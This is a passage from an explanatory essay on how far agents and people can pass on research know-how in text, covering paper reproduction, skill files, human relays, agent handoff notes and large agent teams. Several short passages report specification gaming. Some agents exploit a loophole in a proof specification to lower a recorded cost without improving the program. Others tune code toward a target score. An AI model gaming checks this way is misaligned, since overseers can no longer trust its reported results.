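Unlike the laboratory novices, who had to turn advice on a screen into careful work with their hands, an AI agent repeating a computational study needs no manual skill. The agent is a language model that works in steps, writing code, running it and reading the output. If manual skill were the main thing that papers fail to convey, agents should have little trouble reproducing research done entirely on a computer.

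People can already reproduce a good deal of machine-learning work from text. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them. That is a far better record than the builders of TEA lasers had, although someone who attempts 255 such papers presumably knows the field well. Even so, more than a third of the attempts failed.

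### What machine-learning papers leave out

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 23 papers from a 2024 conference for missing information. They used PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing the papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and 37.3% of those that concern writing the code. Missing hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before they train a model, such as how many examples it processes at once, made up 26.2% of all the gaps.

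Liu and colleagues describe what lies between the paper and the code as tacit knowledge that no document contains. This claim is too strong for hyperparameters. A program cannot run without a value for each one, so the authors' code contained the value even when the paper omitted it, just as the cancer biologists' bottles had the catalogue numbers on them.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a study that used an international survey, but the study's paper and supplement omitted four choices about how to construct the sample. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" to a question about household income. The agents made different defensible choices from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000. The original study's archived code specified all four choices.

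Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a fuller package of files that contains its claims, the code with every setting, the raw results and a record of failed attempts. In their test, agents that had the package answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the paper and its code. Success at reproducing the research rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Evidently, most of the failures had causes other than missing details that the package could supply.

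The record of failed attempts sped up progress on five open-ended research tasks, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything very different from what had already failed. Collins's proposal to report how hard a result was to get might carry a similar risk, though a count of failed runs gives researchers less information about where to look than a description of each one.

### Tacit knowledge redefined for code

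In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PaperRepro, a system that tries to recover what a machine-learning paper omits. They use Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge but define each by what an agent needs to make a choice correctly. Each row of the table also includes the resources in the rows above it.

| Kind | What the agent needs besides the paper | How PaperRepro supplies it |
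|---|---|---|
| Relational | The papers it cites, with their code | Compares the papers and marks each component of the program as one to reuse, adapt or write from scratch |
| Somatic | The output of its own attempts | Runs the program, reads the errors and scores, repairs it and runs it again |
| Collective | Code and test results from many papers in the same area | Reproduces groups of similar papers and writes down the practices that recur and help |

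They tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. The main measure compares the score P of the authors' program with the score P̂ of the agent's:

gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂) × 100%

If the original program scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that does not run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, while the best earlier system, which used the same language model, averaged about 35%.

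To find out what each step contributed, Li, Wang and colleagues removed one at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the comparison of components | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the practices drawn from groups of papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without the filter that picks out the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
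| Without repeated test runs | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Test runs mattered most. But the steps depend on one another, and the four losses for recommendation systems add up to more than 100 percentage points, so each step's separate contribution can't be read from the table. The test runs also had an advantage that has little to do with skill, because the agent compares its score with the published one after each run and keeps editing until the two are close. A program can reach the right score this way for the wrong reasons. It is some reassurance that human experts rated PaperRepro's programs 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 6.2 for the best earlier system.

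The new definition of relational knowledge is fairly close to Collins's, since authors often omit what they assume their readers know from earlier work. It is narrower because Collins's also includes deliberate secrets, which would not be in the code of a cited paper. The other two definitions differ much more from his.

PaperRepro has no body, so it cannot have what Collins calls somatic knowledge. The examples that Li, Wang and colleagues give, such as the order of a table's dimensions or the schedule for training a model, are choices that somebody can write in a line of code. The agent has to find them by trial and error only because nobody told it. Collins would presumably call this relational knowledge that the learner has rediscovered, as the physicists in Perth could find a good length of wire by measuring.

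PaperRepro records its version of collective knowledge in a list, though Collins expected such knowledge to be hard to write down. The early entries concern routine engineering, and later ones include training tricks and advice to simplify part of the method. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave the list to other language models that had not helped compile it, those models did better too, so the knowledge they used from it is explicit.

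Their definition also counts a choice as tacit only if the agent can eventually recover it from these resources, which oddly means that nothing tacit could ever be beyond the agent's reach. PaperRepro is good evidence that much of what machine-learning papers omit can be put into words and code, but it does not test whether software can acquire the kinds of knowledge Collins thought hardest to write down.

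### Twelve answers from one astronomy paper

PaperRepro's agents could aim at the published score. The agents in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of astronomy papers, did not have that help. They received a paper and any accessible supplementary material, and could search the literature, download public data and run code. Some agents read the paper, planned the work and wrote the programs, while others checked the results and settled disagreements.

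The first paper, from 2022, was about very old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed its main qualitative finding, that stars with few heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre. But the paper's selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the astronomers had analysed roughly 18,000 to 20,000. The agents could not reconstruct that count from the paper and the public data.

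They also failed at first to reproduce the size of the region containing these stars, which the paper gives as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light years. Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper did not settle: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the sky close to the plane of the galaxy (two), and whether to correct a known error in the distances (two). They fixed all 12 combinations in advance and ran every one. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

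That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve answers spread evenly over that range would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so one of them would fall within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of any published value in that range. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a matching number does not show that the agents have recovered the authors' reasoning.

The correction for distance is the most interesting of the three choices, because the paper did mention it. Astronomers work out a star's distance from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 seems to be 8.0 kiloparsecs away. The paper's correction adds 0.02, which makes the parallax 0.145 and the distance 6.9 kiloparsecs.

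The agents had read the figure of 0.02 and could do the later calculation, but they did not realize that the figure belonged in it. They made the connection only after the twelve runs had shown how much the correction changed the answer. Wang and colleagues think that an experienced astronomer would have seen the connection at once. The five drug-testing centres had likewise missed the importance of a warning in their protocol. Another sentence in the paper might have helped, but only if it explained where to use the correction.

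Between the first attempt and the twelve runs, Wang and colleagues had agents examine 13 other astronomy papers from *Nature*. In 11 of them, the agents found at least one choice that the paper left to the reader. This is a strict standard, since a paper fails it if a single software setting is missing, and the Milky Way paper is the only one for which anyone measured how much the choices mattered. A few of the agents' queries came from garbled text, such as an exponent that had lost its superscript.

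The agents did sometimes explain a discrepancy. One paper predicts an orbital period of 54.743 days for the outermost of six planets, but gives a measured period of 54.770 days, a difference 133 times the stated error. The agents traced this difference to small departures from exact whole-number ratios between the orbits of neighbouring planets.

All of this concerns one field and one detailed case. The preprint also still has placeholders for the names of the language models, their settings and the number of runs, so for now it too omits details that readers would need to repeat the work.

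### Giving agents the right instructions

Unlike papers, which are written for people who already know the field, skill files are written for agents to follow. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such files help agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including office work, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour, and an automatic test checks whether the agent has passed. The files had to describe how to do a type of task without giving the answer to the specific task being tested.

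They ran 18 combinations of language model and harness, the software through which a model gives commands to a computer. Files that people had selected for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. For three combinations, they also had the agent write its own skill files before it attempted the task:

| Model and harness | No file | File selected by people | File written by the agent |
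|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The agents did worse with their own files than with none. This was partly because some agents never opened the files they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Others followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. An agent that writes a file before it starts the task can also only record what it already knows, so the file is unlikely to help much.

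Model-written instructions can work well. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same skills on 382 workplace tasks. One version was adapted from files that people had published, and the other was drafted by a language model as a general reference. The model-drafted version often did better. These files served many tasks, and the models received the text directly, so they could not fail by not opening the files.

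The good files in SkillsBench contained details of a kind familiar from the laboratory cases: scripts with sensible default values, the quirks of particular data sources, and exact requirements for the output format. They helped most in natural science, where the pass rate rose by 28.8 percentage points, and least in mathematics, where it rose by 9.7. Li, Liu and colleagues think the models had already learned more of what they needed for mathematics and programming.

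Files of compact or standard length came with gains of about 20 points, while the most comprehensive files came with a gain of only 0.7 points. Because these files belonged to different tasks, the longest may have been written for tasks that no file could help much.

The average gain probably overstates what a typical file would do. Li, Liu and colleagues excluded tasks from the benchmark if the file made no measurable difference. They also had no control in which agents received an equally long but irrelevant text. And they gave agents the right files for each task, whereas agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever their owners have installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a way to test that choice, using agents that also keep a memory of earlier work.

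*SoK* (2026) reports that an early version of SkillsBench found a gain of 16.2 points from a starting level of 24.3%. The later gain is almost the same size although the agents started from a higher level, so better models have not yet made the files redundant. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) results of 19 November, the ten models for which Vals AI shows the gain also improved, by 17.6 to 25.4 points. The best agent with skill files, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 69.8% of the tasks, so it failed about three in ten even with suitable instructions.

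### Files that make agents do worse

In 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did slightly worse with the files selected for them. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied how this happens. They compared pairs of runs that used the same model, task and computer and differed only in the skill file. If an agent failed with one file but passed with another or with none, they treated the first file as a possible cause of the failure. They also collected pairs in which both runs passed but one took more than twice as long, or used more than twice as much text, as the other. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 125 failures and 182 cases of wasted effort.

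Only two of the 125 failures came from a file that did not suit the task at all. In 86, the file was on the right subject, but the agent got a required part wrong, left it out, or never finished because the procedure was too long. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the suspect file, the agent divided by GDP but did not multiply by 100. Another task required several adjustable settings, including the choice of language model. The file's example showed how to adjust every setting except the language model, and the agent copied that omission.

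In 24 more failures, the agent put its work in the wrong place, usually because it followed the standard layout for such projects instead of the task's instructions. In 13, the file led the agent to change the computer's software. One agent found an old version of a program, installed a new version and tested its work on that, but the examiners tested it on the old version.

Wasted effort had a similar cause. In 67 of the 182 cases, the agent checked its work far more than it needed to, often because the file contained a checklist. In another 30, it followed an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have done. The file's length was the main cause in only 46.

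The skill files were mostly correct for the work their writers had in mind, but the agent took a default, an example or a precaution as a requirement. Some laser builders had made the same mistake with the exact equations for their electrodes. Writers need to explain when a step is optional, but they may not think to do so without seeing the reader's task.

The numbers do not measure how often skill files do harm, because Dong and colleagues searched for harmful cases. In 87 of the 125 failures, they showed that a different file worked, but not that the agent would have passed with no file. Chance may explain some of the others. An agent that passes a task half the time will fail the first run and pass the second in a quarter of all pairs, even if the files have no effect. Reading the agents' steps helped exclude such cases, but repeating each pair of runs would have been a stronger check.

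### Files made from successful work

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their own skill files before doing the task, whereas the system described in *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) writes them afterwards. Chalef, Evans and colleagues work for Zep AI, which sells the system. It records each attempt but bases procedures only on successes that something other than the agent, such as an automatic test, has confirmed. One language model drafts the procedure, citing the recorded events behind each step, and another checks the draft against those events.

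In the main experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted tasks in bank customer support, business operations, and operating simulated apps through code. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the files made from its work. They did better with the files in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

Most of the benefit came on tasks the strong model had solved. On banking tasks it passed in all four attempts, the cheaper models improved by 17.0 points. On tasks it never passed, they improved by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The files mainly let one model repeat what another had already done. This is useful to a business that handles the same request every day, but it is a weaker kind of learning than the laser builders needed, because each had to get a somewhat different apparatus working.

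A household game gives better evidence of transfer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 204 games in which it had to find, heat, cool or move objects by typing commands. Zep's system turned its successes into 22 skill files. With these files, the same model's success rate in rooms it had never seen rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. On games that involved heating something, it rose from 4% to 65%. The files drew only on the small model's own play, but the language models that wrote them may have been stronger than it.

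Experience can also make a skill file too narrow. Belikova and colleagues had a system revise a skill file for handling PDF documents, using either project managers' tasks or data scientists' tasks. Each revised file improved results on the kind of task it came from, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but worsened results on the other kind. Zep's system made a related mistake when it merged the procedures for two tasks about a music collection. One task concerned songs the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other concerned songs "liked or downloaded", but the merged file kept only one of the rules. In both cases, the record of what had worked was correct, but it led to a wrong instruction because it did not show which other tasks the procedure would suit.

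### What practice adds to reading

A skill file changes what a model has in its context, and the model has to read it again for every task. Training changes the model itself. Ge, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGym*, turned skill files that people had written into 2,756 practice tasks, each with its own data and an automatic check of the result. Four strong models made 48,152 attempts and succeeded in 8,364. Ge and colleagues then trained a smaller model to imitate the successful attempts, which averaged 49 commands or other uses of a tool. These are its pass rates on SkillsBench:

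| Harness | Untrained, no file | Untrained, with file | Trained, no file | Trained, with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 33.0% |
| Claude Code | 12.1% | 23.3% | 26.8% | 51.5% |

Under both harnesses, the trained model did better without the files than the untrained model did with them. But in Claude Code, having a file raised the untrained model's pass rate by 11 points and the trained model's by 25. Training on worked attempts therefore improved the model's performance without files and also seems to have made it better at using them. The untrained model resembled Ryle's stupid chess player, who is given maxims but cannot apply them well.

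However, this training was "practice" only in a loose sense. The small model learned by imitating complete records of other models at work, not by attempting the tasks and learning from its own mistakes, which Ge and colleagues leave for future work. This is closer to watching an experienced colleague, except that the training adjusted the model until it would have acted the same way. The records include much that a skill file leaves out, such as what the other model looked at first, what went wrong and how it recovered.

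The training may also have taught little that was specific to the files. Only 1,081 of the 2,756 tasks were ones that a test agent solved with the file but not without it, and the agent opened the file that the task came from in only 37% of the successful attempts. The trained model also improved by 19 points in Claude Code on a separate test of general computer work. It had probably learned, among other things, to persist through long tasks and check its results. Training on the same number of attempts at unrelated tasks would show how much of the improvement came from the procedures in the files.

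A model may also be able to benefit from practice without being trained. Chalef and colleagues compared their files for the household game with a published method that trains the same small model on its own attempts. Training raised the model's success rate from 62.9% to 76.6%. The files produced a larger gain, from 42.8% to 75.4%, but only raised the rate from 74.6% to 82.8% when the model started with a better example in its instructions. They could not compare the two methods directly because the paper on the training method did not include the example it had used, and the choice of example alone changes the starting score by about 32 points.

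The household game suggests that practice helps partly by revealing what to write down. The small model already had general knowledge of microwaves, but it had to succeed a few times before the commands for heating an object in that game, and their order, could be written down. Once the system had put these into a file, the model could read them instead of working them out again. The model could already read a procedure and adapt it to a new room fairly well, so Zep's files did not have to teach that. In SkillGym, that ability seems to have been much of what the untrained model lacked, and the right file did not supply it.

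## Passing problems on through notes in human relays and AI teams

Unlike a skill file, which describes how to do a type of task, a handoff note is about one particular task that its writer has left unfinished. It has to cover what already works, what has failed and what to do next, for a reader who may be just as skilled as the writer but has seen none of the earlier work. In 2018 Ought tested how far human programmers could get by passing problems on in this way, and AI agents now do it routinely.

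### A programming relay with ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed the game after reading Paul Christiano, who devised HCH. In his version, the first player receives an email with a hard programming problem and has ten minutes to write an email to the second player. New players continue in this way until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris expected players to spend some turns organizing the work, for example by listing approaches to investigate or shortening earlier notes. He guessed that he could build the visible part of a website this way in less than twice the usual time, because each step follows obviously from the last. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute turns would let him translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools.

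Ought ran the game from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led the project, with advice from Owain Evans. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks the final answer, so it was clear whether a relay had succeeded.

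The 103 volunteers began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four of them. The organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at the slowest pace one person could have solved 32 in 48 hours. In the longest relay, 41 players had almost seven hours between them and did not find the answer.

This comparison is unfair to the relay, because the players spread their effort thinly. Forty-eight hours is only 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. A lone programmer who stopped after 50 minutes might also have left many of those unfinished. Nobody timed similar programmers working alone on the same problems, so the solo times are only estimates. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at such problems than the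 usual way of working.

### Forty-one players and a one-line bug

In the longest relay, players tried to count pandigital step numbers, which contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which each digit differs by one from its neighbours. Their program kept a flag for each digit to record whether a number contained it. One line set the flag for the first digit to "False", as though that digit were missing. The players made substantial progress, but the bug was still there when the last of them finished. Each had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and a long program before looking for a mistake.

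A small test would probably have exposed the error. The only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, since the same digits in ascending order would start with a zero. If the rest of the program was right, the faulty version would have missed this number because its first digit is not repeated, and would have counted no ten-digit numbers instead of one. Project Euler checks only the final answer, so it did not help the players find the error. If the notes had included this test and its correct result, any later player could have discovered that the program was wrong without understanding how it worked.

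One participant later recalled opening some problems to find a ten-page document of everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it could take the whole turn. This player made the most progress when the notes described a task that could be done without understanding the whole problem. One puzzle about prime numbers, for example, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which was doable in ten minutes. Players began to label their notes and strike through the parts others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

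Many of the laboratory papers gave their readers too little detail. The relay documents sometimes contained more than their readers could use in the time they had, and could still leave out the one fact that mattered.

Some relays went better. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. On another problem, players got within 0.00000001 of the correct value after 13 attempts, but this still counted as a failure.

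The relay also differed from HCH in ways that could have helped or hurt its results. Each player in the relay's chain inherited the whole problem, whereas a worker in HCH's tree can receive a small question that makes sense on its own. The players were also different people, while HCH consists of copies of one person. Shlegeris expected the work to go more slowly when the previous programmer had a very different style, a problem copies would not have. Goldhaber thought afterwards that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulties. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, a program that let people divide tasks into trees.

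### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each person saw only one step of it. Each argument supported a true or false claim about a film review and quoted the review as evidence. Participants did not see the review itself.

People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, because they had nothing to judge it by. When the argument had one or two levels of supporting steps, the combined judgments beat chance across a range of settings, because people could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. But they disagreed considerably about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

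Disagreement does so much damage because wrong rejections compound across steps. If people wrongly reject a sound step one time in five, and a single rejection is enough to reject the whole argument, a sound argument with five steps will survive only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time.

Asking several people to judge each step would correct independent mistakes but not a gap in knowledge that they all share, and the same is true of voting among language models. In an invented example, a step quotes a reviewer who calls the acting superb and concludes that the reviewer liked the film. The step looks sound to judges who see only the quote, even if the next sentence of the review says that the acting could not save the film. That sentence is easy to pass on, but someone who has read the review has to realize that the judges need it.

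### Notes between an agent's sessions

These two experiments were small, and AI developers now have far more experience of such handovers. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, so a long project takes many sessions, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift.

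Anthropic's engineers found that even Claude Opus 4.5 would fall short if they simply asked it to build a copy of the company's chatbot website. The agent often tried to do everything at once and ran out of context partway through, so the next session had to guess what it had been doing. The software could summarize a conversation that grew too long, but the summary did not always give the next session clear instructions. Later in the project, a new session would sometimes see that many features worked and declare the whole job done.

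To remedy this, the engineers had the first session prepare a workspace for the later ones. It creates a progress file, a script that starts the program, and a git repository, which stores every version of the code with a description of each change. It also writes a list of required features, more than 200 for the chatbot website, with steps for testing each one. Every feature starts out marked as failing. Each later session makes a little progress and leaves the code in working order. AI Engineer (2026) adds that Anthropic chose a structured data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

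With the list, a new session does not have to judge from a half-built website whether anything is missing. The rule about working code also reduces how much the note must explain, because the next session inherits fewer unresolved problems. However, this evidence comes from engineers' experience, not a controlled comparison of sessions with and without each file.

By April 2026 Anthropic was selling a shared memory for agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a set of files that several agents can use at once, with a log showing which session made each entry. A user who doubts an entry can trace it and restore an earlier version. But Anthropic acknowledges that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. In Collins's terms this is mismatched salience, here between an agent and an equally skilled successor.

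### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates a program that people have written into instructions for a processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

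The agents could not send each other messages, and no agent managed the rest. An agent claimed a job by putting a text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, git made the later one choose another. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Carlini instructed the agents to keep detailed introductory notes and progress files for newcomers. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed.

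Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. An agent will work towards whatever the tests reward, so a flaw in them can lead it to solve the wrong problem. He also kept the tests' output to a few lines so that useless text would not fill the agents' context. The relay's ten-page documents had caused people similar trouble.

Hundreds of separate tests were easy to share out, but building Linux was one huge job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler:

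1. The test compiles a random selection of most of the Linux files with GCC and the remainder with the new compiler.
2. If Linux then runs, the new compiler has handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If Linux fails, the agent hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again, until it has narrowed down the fault.

If one file in 1,000 is causing the failure and each test rules out half of the remaining files, ten tests are enough to find it. Different agents could now fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another search.

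The 41 programmers in the relay had no comparable way to find a mistake in code they didn't have time to understand. But the method depended on GCC, which people had already spent decades improving. Agents working on an unsolved problem have no finished answer to compare their work with.

The compiler still produces programs that run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off, and it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Late in development, new features often broke old ones. In a blog post, Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the code but thought that automating implementation makes design more important. Carlini considered the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Tests can show whether a program gives the right output, but they are a poor way to pass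 on a sense of good design.

### Machine-checked proofs in place of trust

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check than ordinary software tests. In *Agent Hunt* (2026), four agents competed and cooperated to rewrite mathematics so that a computer could check it. An agent could reserve a theorem for up to 24 hours by paying a tenth of its reward in simulated money. The 234 lines of rules forbade agents to change existing definitions or theorem statements, since an agent could otherwise have made its job easier by changing what it had to prove. Before submitting their work, agents also had to run scripts that checked whether they had handled rewards and reservations correctly.

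Google DeepMind used machine checking to let teams of agents build on each other's work. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents design programs for quantum computers, many of them too large to test on any existing machine. The researchers specified what each program must do in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had to fill in the program, the resources it would use, and proofs that both were correct. A separate verifier checked every submission and confirmed that the agents had not altered the specification.

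The teams shared what they learned through a wiki and scheduled conferences. They filled the wiki with verified programs, reusable pieces of proof and notes on dead ends, and criticized each other's unproved ideas at the conferences. For three scientific simulations, they reduced the computing resources needed by the best earlier programs by factors of about 2.5, 8 and 12. In one of these, the leading team changed eight times, and the final program combined techniques from three teams.

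Shirobokov and colleagues traced where the idea behind each improvement had come from once both channels were in use. They measured cost on a logarithmic scale, so that halving it counted equally whether it was high or low:

| Origin of the idea | Average share of the cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Within the team that made the improvement | 61% |
| Conferences with other teams | 24% |
| Other teams' wiki entries or proof files | 15% |

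The share from other teams varied from 13% in one simulation to 63% in another. One idea began as a conference proposal, and another team refined and proved it. It lowered the cost by 34%. The wiki also prevented some wasted effort. After one team proved that a tempting shortcut could not work, its note stopped two proposals from other teams.

These shares do not measure how much worse the teams would have done without the wiki or the conferences, since a team might have found the same idea later on its own. Shirobokov and colleagues also say that credit is often hard to divide. The 61% includes ideas from teams of several agents, whose members may have exchanged plenty of text with each other.

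Machine checking let a team use a stranger's proof without reviewing it or knowing how the stranger had found it, whereas the Glasgow physicists had needed days beside a Russian colleague before they trusted his sapphire readings. But the check only confirmed that a proof met the specification, which could itself be flawed. Some agents found a loophole in how the specification counted one type of operation, and used it to lower the recorded count without improving the program. Researchers and teams of agents closed such loopholes by revising the specification, which they could do only if they understood what it was meant to require.

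### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 5 September 2026 a system of OpenAI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the scale of the effort:

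| | Navier–Stokes effort |
|---|---|
| Agents running at once in the successful group | On the order of 10,000 |
| Time from the first launch to the solution | About 88 hours |
| Messages that agents sent | 2.7 million |
| Text that agents produced | About 130 billion tokens (word fragments) |
| Additional time to put the proof into Lean and check it | 17 hours |

If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours and sent all the messages, each would have sent about 270, or three an hour. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message, so unless the messages were very long, most of what an agent wrote never went to another agent. These are rough averages, because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the week.

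OpenAI disclosed that agents could communicate within their own group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. It did not publish the messages or explain how the agents divided the problem. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agents handed over unfinished work, explained ideas at length, or mostly reported which approaches had failed.

OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours to solve a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. Dan Roberts, one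 of the researchers, compared the staff's role to a bumble bee's in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

People chose the problem, moved the agents, and decided when groups should share ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Without such people, the workers in a tree would have to make these decisions themselves.

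OpenAI also had useful outside information. It launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. The rumour was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had actually solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. Willison (2026) suggests that merely knowing of an unpublished solution could now prompt a company to spend millions of dollars on getting there first, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions. News that others had built an atomic bomb had a similar effect on later weapons programmes.

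The Lean check, which came after the agents had found the proof, established that thousands of agents exchanging text had arrived at a correct argument. Lean guided the search in DeepMind's quantum work, but OpenAI does not say that it did so here. During the 88 hours, OpenAI's agents may have had to rely much more on their own ability to recognize a bad argument.

### How much depends on the worker

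Better models account for a good deal of the progress since the early agent teams. Carlini gave each model in the Claude 4 series the compiler task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini kept improving the tests as he noticed the agents' mistakes, so the tests may have differed between models too.

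Stronger models can also make some of the systems built around them unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared its context limit. To prevent this, the engineers had it start again with a fresh context, a workaround they report was no longer needed with Opus 4.5. OpenAI switched to a further trained model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, but the effort also gained more agents, the Euler solution and ideas from other groups, so nobody can say how much the new model contributed.

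An agent's session also involves much more work than a turn in the relay. A person would need about 20 minutes, twice the length of a turn, just to read ten pages, or about 5,000 words. In the compiler project, the average session took in about a million tokens and produced 70,000. The input figure counts text again each time the model rereads it, but the output alone is roughly 50,000 words of reasoning and code. The agents' success therefore doesn't show that ten-minute human turns would have worked with better notes. Shlegeris had thought the relay would be impossible with ten-second turns and quite a bit easier with two-week turns.

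The compiler agents also inherited code and tests. A newcomer can run code to find out what it does, even if the previous worker described it badly or not at all. An experimenter could test how much the notes added by running the same model on the same project twice, deleting the progress files between sessions in one run but keeping the code and tests. If both runs went equally well, the code and tests would have been enough to carry the work forward. Notes would probably matter more for an unproved mathematical idea, because it gives a successor nothing to run.

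## What an HCH tree can carry in text messages

Agents in the compiler project could run the code that earlier sessions had left behind. A node in HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves, receives only written messages from other nodes. But every node is a copy of the same person and starts with everything that person had learned before the task, so the copies only have to put into words what they learn during it. Depending on the problem, that may be very little or most of what anyone would need to solve it.

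### How the tree answers a question

In Christiano's original account of 2016, the person is called Hugh and consults his copies through a question-answering machine. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. Hugh might do it like this:

1. He splits the problem into 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and asks the machine each of these.
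2. A separate copy of Hugh receives each question. It doesn't know that the original problem was about 351. It answers if it can, and otherwise splits its question again.
3. The answers come back as text: 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019.
4. Hugh adds them and returns 1,761,669.

In the ideal version the copies reply instantly, so Hugh does not run out of time while they work.

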